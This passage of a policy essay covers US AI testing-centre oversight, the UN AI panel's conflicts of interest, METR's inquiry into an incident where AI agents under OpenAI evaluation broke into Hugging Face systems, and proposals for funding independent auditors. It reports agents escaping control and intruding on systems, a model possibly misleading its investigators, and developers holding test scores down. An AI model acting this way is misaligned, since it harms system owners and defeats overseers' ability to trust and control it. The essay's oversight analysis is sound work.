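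The 30-day maximum therefore runs before release to the trusted partners, not before public release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Under the European code, 20 working days (about four weeks) is appropriate for testing most risks, so the American window leaves room for one thorough evaluation and little time to repeat it. The order also rules out any compulsory licence or clearance. A model can be covered without having failed a test, and its developer can decline the whole procedure.

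The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer stays out, the secret criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order provides no new money. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details about models and software flaws, which would make those systems attractive targets.

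### Fewer published results

Within a week of the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. The reported reason was growing fear that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

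The centre still published some assessments during the pause. On 17 July CAISI (2026), as the centre then called itself, published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. CAISI rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of an American model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability as similar to that of one released four months earlier. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models' safeguards did. The same month the centre and its British counterpart published a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

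The GLM-5.2 report shows what readers lose when such work stops. Its chart places models on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves about 91%. The chart shows margins of error, and an appendix explains the method, so another laboratory could challenge the result.

Members of both parties objected to the pause. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the missing agreements and the blocked reports. He also complained that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models,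 although under the administration's own AI plan it was supposed to test for them and publish "as appropriate".

### A framework for a chosen few

The government finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies but had mostly left out smaller firms and those that release their models for anyone to download.

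In early September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the group's argument that a large company that knows the rules can prepare a model for review, while a small one has to guess. The meetings on pain trials, where drug companies paid to discuss test design in private with FDA staff, carried a similar risk, but in this case the government chose which companies to invite.

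CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists was still asking the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. In early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor this self-policing.

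### Reporting to the White House

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information of a plan to move three of the testing centre's senior officials to the White House. According to the Reuters article, a White House official blamed problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, whom Lutnick had invited in about April to co-manage the centre.

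By November the arrangement was similar but less formal. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

There is a fair argument for having the testers report to the White House, where they may get a hearing and perhaps a larger budget. In the dispute over Mythos and Fable, the centre had sound technical knowledge but was too far from the people who decided. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, especially as the President prefers companies to police themselves. Burns's removal supports the critics, since the White House could dismiss a director within four days even when the centre was formally two levels down in another department.

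The case for secrecy is stronger than the case for closeness. A detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers could help a criminal choose which model to use. Developers could train a model on published test questions, which would make its score meaningless, and could use a published threshold to work out how far to hold a score down. Classified benchmarks avoid these problems, and few organisations know as much about cyberattacks as the NSA.

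But those reasons for secrecy apply to the questions and the threshold, not to the procedure, the criteria for trusted partners or a summary of past results. Secret tests are also harder to correct. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the bad results of its Idaho cooling tests secret, and the stricter temperature limit came after a public hearing at which opponents could question the commission's experts.

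### Who could check the NSA

Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous because several agencies develop the benchmarks together, but the director makes the final decision on the threshold.

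Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research and development centres, such as the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The centres are outside organisations that work mainly for the government under long contracts, so they don't depend on AI companies for money, and they already have secure buildings and staff who can handle secrets. The assessors would check the evaluations, officials would still make the decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The Federation has also proposed a federally backed clearinghouse for evaluations.

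This would answer most of the security objections but would cause some delay. The assessors would not be fully independent, because the centres Liu names work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could tell the agency that a benchmark was badly designed, but they would be criticising a customer.

In July 2026 six House members from both parties proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits by firms or individuals accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). A more modest bill would write the testing centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The reactor safety committee survived an order that cut it to its legal minimum, which suggests that putting the centre's duties into law might matter more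 than the funding.

### A risk study from the President's council

The administration has asked one outside panel about the dangers of AI. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the council as a body of up to 24 people from industry, academia and government, with the President's science adviser as one of its two chairs.

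The council's first members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has backed OpenAI, according to OnMSFT. They understand the industry as well as anyone, and if they agreed on a risk, other companies would find it hard to dismiss. But they also have a great deal to lose if the report recommends compulsory tests. Members of Europe's scientific panel must be independent of AI developers, which rules out Zuckerberg. If that rule also covered investors and suppliers, it would rule out all five. Kratsios, who co-chairs the council as science adviser, is also one of the two officials Lutnick invited to manage the testing centre.

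## Who pays AI's independent experts and testers

Several people who run or finance technology companies advise President Trump on AI risk. The United Nations tried to limit the influence of such interests when it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met on 3 March 2026. Within seven months, the panel also faced questions about money because of reported ties to donors who had funded AI companies. Organisations that test AI models faced similar questions. During 2026, American states and research groups worked on ways for developers to pay for tests without controlling the testers.

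### Forty experts and no public declarations

The UN panel summarises existing research, including test results, in annual reports and shorter briefs for governments, but does not test models itself. More than 2,600 people answered the open call for members (Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*). The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them in February 2026. The General Assembly then appointed all 40 until February 2029 (IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*). Members serve as individuals, not for their governments or employers. Ukraine still raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

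The governments that negotiated the panel widely agreed that it should be free of influence from big technology companies. But they could not agree on detailed operating principles, and their resolution did not say how the panel would set its rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts this with the UN-backed panels on climate and biodiversity, where all the member states together decide the rules on conflicts of interest. It also reports that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Panel member Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

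The panel's preliminary report, which came out by early July, named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that it gave no funding amounts or conditions and no declarations of individual members' interests. Dignum supported creating the panel and had served on the UN advisory body that recommended it. Other scientific bodies do more to publish or review their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the climate panel has a standing committee that reviews confidential ones. Europe's own scientific panel on AI publishes its members' declarations.

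### What the UN acknowledged

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN panel chose this incident for its first brief, released on 21 September. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

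The four members' jobs, the names of the panel's funders and the missing declarations are documented. Ahmed's account of ties to OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers is an allegation in a press investigation, and the UN's reported response partly supports it. But acknowledging a conflict is not admitting bias, and there is no public evidence that any donor changed what the panel wrote. Tucker and colleagues had likewise said in July that the lack of disclosure was not evidence of capture.

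The brief was critical of OpenAI. In the United Nations' announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". If donors had any influence, it may have been over the panel's choice of subjects. Tucker and colleagues noted that the preliminary report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems, in line with the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but said that readers could not tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the choice of members.

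Defenders of panels like this one often say that few AI experts are free of such ties, and there is a good deal of truth in that. Industry pays for much of AI research, and according to an article in Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of frontier models is inside the companies that build them. A panel without any of these people would know less. But the UN had about 65 applicants for every seat. If only one in ten had been free of ties, there would still have been more than six for each place, though the UN also had to balance regions, sexes and specialisms. A shortage of experts without ties also doesn't explain why a panel would leave its members' interests unpublished.

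Disclosure of financial ties matters more when a body does not vote in public. Researchers could measure the small effect of such ties on FDA advisers' votes because they knew how each adviser had voted. The UN panel publishes one agreed text, with a note that no member endorses every point, so outsiders cannot tell how the text would differ without the members who have ties.

### Six days at OpenAI

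OpenAI also let outsiders examine the incident. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR published the result on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation was a clear example of temporary scrutiny, with three people, seven questions and an end date.

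No regulator ordered the inquiry. On 28 July METR publicly set out how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and the next day it agreed terms with OpenAI. Six of the inquiry's seven questions resembled ones METR had suggested. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour, and set the dates the inquiry would cover. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, what the company planned to change, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

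The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, which is more than METR had at OpenAI.

| What METR says investigators need | What METR had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | It could run the public model, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
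| Complete records | About 1,300 transcripts, with the models' written reasoning, covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
| To interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data | Nothing, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided the rest and invited the team back twice, bringing the visits to six days in total. METR said this greatly improved the report, but nothing obliged OpenAI to extend the visit.

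METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models because the three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They relied on the public model to read the evidence, although a version of it had taken part in the incident. METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times, and OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations in the public one. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI cut nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. METR also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

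METR explains in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a damaging report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The footnote is unusually candid, and it shows that refusing a fee removes only one kind of dependence. METR could learn almost nothing about the incident without OpenAI's consent, whereas the particle specialists whom the EPA dismissed in 2018 could publish what they liked because the studies they were judging were already public.

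A commenter on a copy of the METR report on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this for serious incidents. METR thinks the inquiry set an excellent precedent. Both can be right, because the inquiry produced facts that the public would otherwise have had only from OpenAI, but on terms that OpenAI could have refused.

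### Donors behind the testers

Organisations that don't charge developers need other funding. In November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced the funding and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that aims to direct donations where they will do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

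Bak-Coleman's example is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and director of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of the charities in this network. Bak-Coleman objects to the structure and does not argue that Hedley or anyone else is biased. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if Shell and BP stood in place of the AI companies.

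The comparison is fair as far as appearances go. METR's written policy uses much the same standard, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every tie would have "materially less trust in the assessment". But while an oil company that funds a charity presumably wants good news about oil, a donor who fears AI might welcome bad news about AI models. A donor with shares in a developer might not, and some people both fear AI and own such shares. The ties are therefore a reason for doubt, but they don't show which way a report would lean.

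### An invented contract

Most outside testing still happens when a developer invites it or pays for it. Suppose a developer hires a small firm for $200,000 to find out whether a new model can break into a computer network without help. The developer considers the model dangerous if it succeeds in at least half its attempts. The model is due for release in 15 working days. The contract lets the developer read the draft report and remove confidential details, and the developer pays half the fee when it accepts the final version.

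The model succeeds in 9 attempts out of 20, or 45%. The testers suspect that it would do better with more suitable tools, which they have not had time to build. They also know that 20 attempts is a small sample. A model that would succeed 55% of the time in the long run would succeed in 9 or fewer of 20 attempts about a quarter of the time. They ask for another week. The developer politely replies that the launch date cannot move.

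The firm writes that the model scored below the danger threshold "under the conditions tested". The developer asks the firm to move the paragraph about the tools to an appendix, saying this would make the report clearer, and the firm agrees. The developer releases a new model every two months, and its contracts provide $1.2 million of the $3 million the firm earns each year. One of the testers has applied for a job on the developer's safety team.

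The pressure came through the developer's choice of firm, the deadline, the limited tools, the editing, the next contract and the job, without anyone lying or asking anyone to lie. A rule against paying for favourable results would not have prevented any of these pressures.

### Licences for verifiers

A public authority can protect the testers by deciding who may call themselves independent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, review a burst of American laws that do this. An independent verification organisation is an outside body licensed to check whether an AI system meets set requirements.

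Connecticut's law, passed in May 2026, created a pilot programme in which the state can choose up to five such organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Companies take part voluntarily, and a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" that may help it defend civil cases. In September, California created a system of state approval for verifiers. Verifiers will need this approval by 2028, but developers don't have to use them.

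Illinois went further, requiring the largest developers to have an outside audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that decides who qualifies. A firm that depends on audit fees from four or five developers might have trouble staying financially independent of them. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill from July in Congress, would require licensed organisations to carry out checks every six months.

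A licence keeps out firms that are incompetent or that a developer owns, but it does not by itself change who pays the firms. Under today's practice, the developer would pick a licensed firm and pay it directly, so the firm in the invented contract would still have the same reasons to agree to the appendix. The state could revoke the firm's licence if it had grounds, as Ohio's proposed law would allow when a verifier's independence is compromised. But the developer could drop the firm without giving a reason.

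Connecticut's legal benefit also makes a favourable finding more valuable, which strengthens the incentive to look for a lenient verifier. The state's standards limit a verifier's leniency if they are precise enough to leave little room for interpretation.

### Someone between the payer and the tester

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI developers should not choose their own testers. Developers' companies would pay compulsory fees, on a sliding scale, into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would invite licensed testers to bid, and a committee would assign the work. The fund would pay testers at agreed stages, such as the delivery of the evidence, and would not pay more for favourable results or for finding more failures. A developer could object to a tester for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement. An oversight body would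 check samples of completed work and could revoke a tester's licence.

Parts of this have precedents. Since 2002, American law has made public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, but this is a weaker precedent because the companies still choose and pay the investigators who run the trials. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the EPA and the motor industry, and has one committee to choose research and another to review it. Kehoe's laboratory, which got most of its money from the lead industry, had no such separation.

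Two other proposals would pool developers' money but rely less on compulsion. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by fees from participating companies. Joining would be voluntary, but a company that joined could not drop its auditor over an unfavourable report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers start a shared fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. This would be quicker to set up, but the companies' association would hold the money.

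A federal clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and sees private auditors under government oversight as a way to avoid this problem. But the White House removed the director of the government's AI testing centre after four days, and it might want a say in who ran the clearinghouse.

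### Rules for the auditors themselves

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the auditors' interests. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they check, and standard contract terms so that a developer cannot shop around for a friendly auditor. They also want a cooling-off period for people moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. An "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation.

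In the invented contract, the tester who had applied to the safety team would have to wait before taking the job, and readers would learn that one customer provided 40% of the firm's income. The developer would still pay the firm. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying, but their scheme does not require one. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers could see how far the auditors had relied on the company's word. Today's best practice reaches only the lowest level, and the two highest are not yet feasible.

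| Arrangement | Path of the money | Who picks the tester | Who can remove the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer to tester | Developer | Developer, by not renewing |
| Licence alone | Developer to tester | Developer, from licensed firms | The state, by ending the licence; the developer, by not renewing |
| Fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Developers, by law, to a fund, then to the tester | A committee of the fund | The oversight body |
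| Clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists | Developers who opt in, through a fee scheme, to the auditor | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, as accreditor |
| Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Developer to auditor, until there is a better model | Developer, under terms that limit shopping around | The accrediting body |

Many of the people behind these proposals have a stake in them. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models and might get some of the resulting work. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and helped write Europe's code, is also a contributor. Two of Kalkar's co-authors helped found a forum for the kind of real-world testing that their paper recommends, and the paper discloses this. They may well be right, and few others know enough to write such proposals,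 but people defend the UN panel with the same argument.

### Too few testers, too much leniency, too little access

All of these schemes need qualified people, but Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that evaluators and developers share friends, networks and views about which risks matter. A register of interests would not record any of these connections or views. Cooling-off periods would shrink the pool further, at least at first, because many of the best testers have worked for a developer or would like to. According to the Fortune article, the FRONTIER AI Act is likely to enlarge the pool by creating demand, and Europe's code may do the same. But training people takes time, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

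Testers who compete for customers may do so by being lenient. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. A pooled fund removes this temptation because the fund, not the developer, assigns the next job, though testers may feel a milder temptation to please the committee. Random checks of finished work would help with both problems if competent reviewers had time to do them.

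Access is the hardest problem to solve with money alone. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often have limited time, information and access to models, and that Europe's code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Deep access is expensive for both sides, because the developer has to protect its secrets and spare staff to answer questions, while the tester needs secure premises and a lot of computing power. METR used about $67,000 worth of OpenAI's models a day. Much of this expense would recur, because leading developers release models about every two months and Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse when the underlying system changes. Kalkar and colleagues suggest one inexpensive rule, letting testers report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which would stop developers from improving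 their results by withholding information.

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access like that of employees, and Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture. This makes access easier, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions soon arose over what the evaluators could publish. Bak-Coleman traces the idea to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. But those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a power station's owner cannot replace them.
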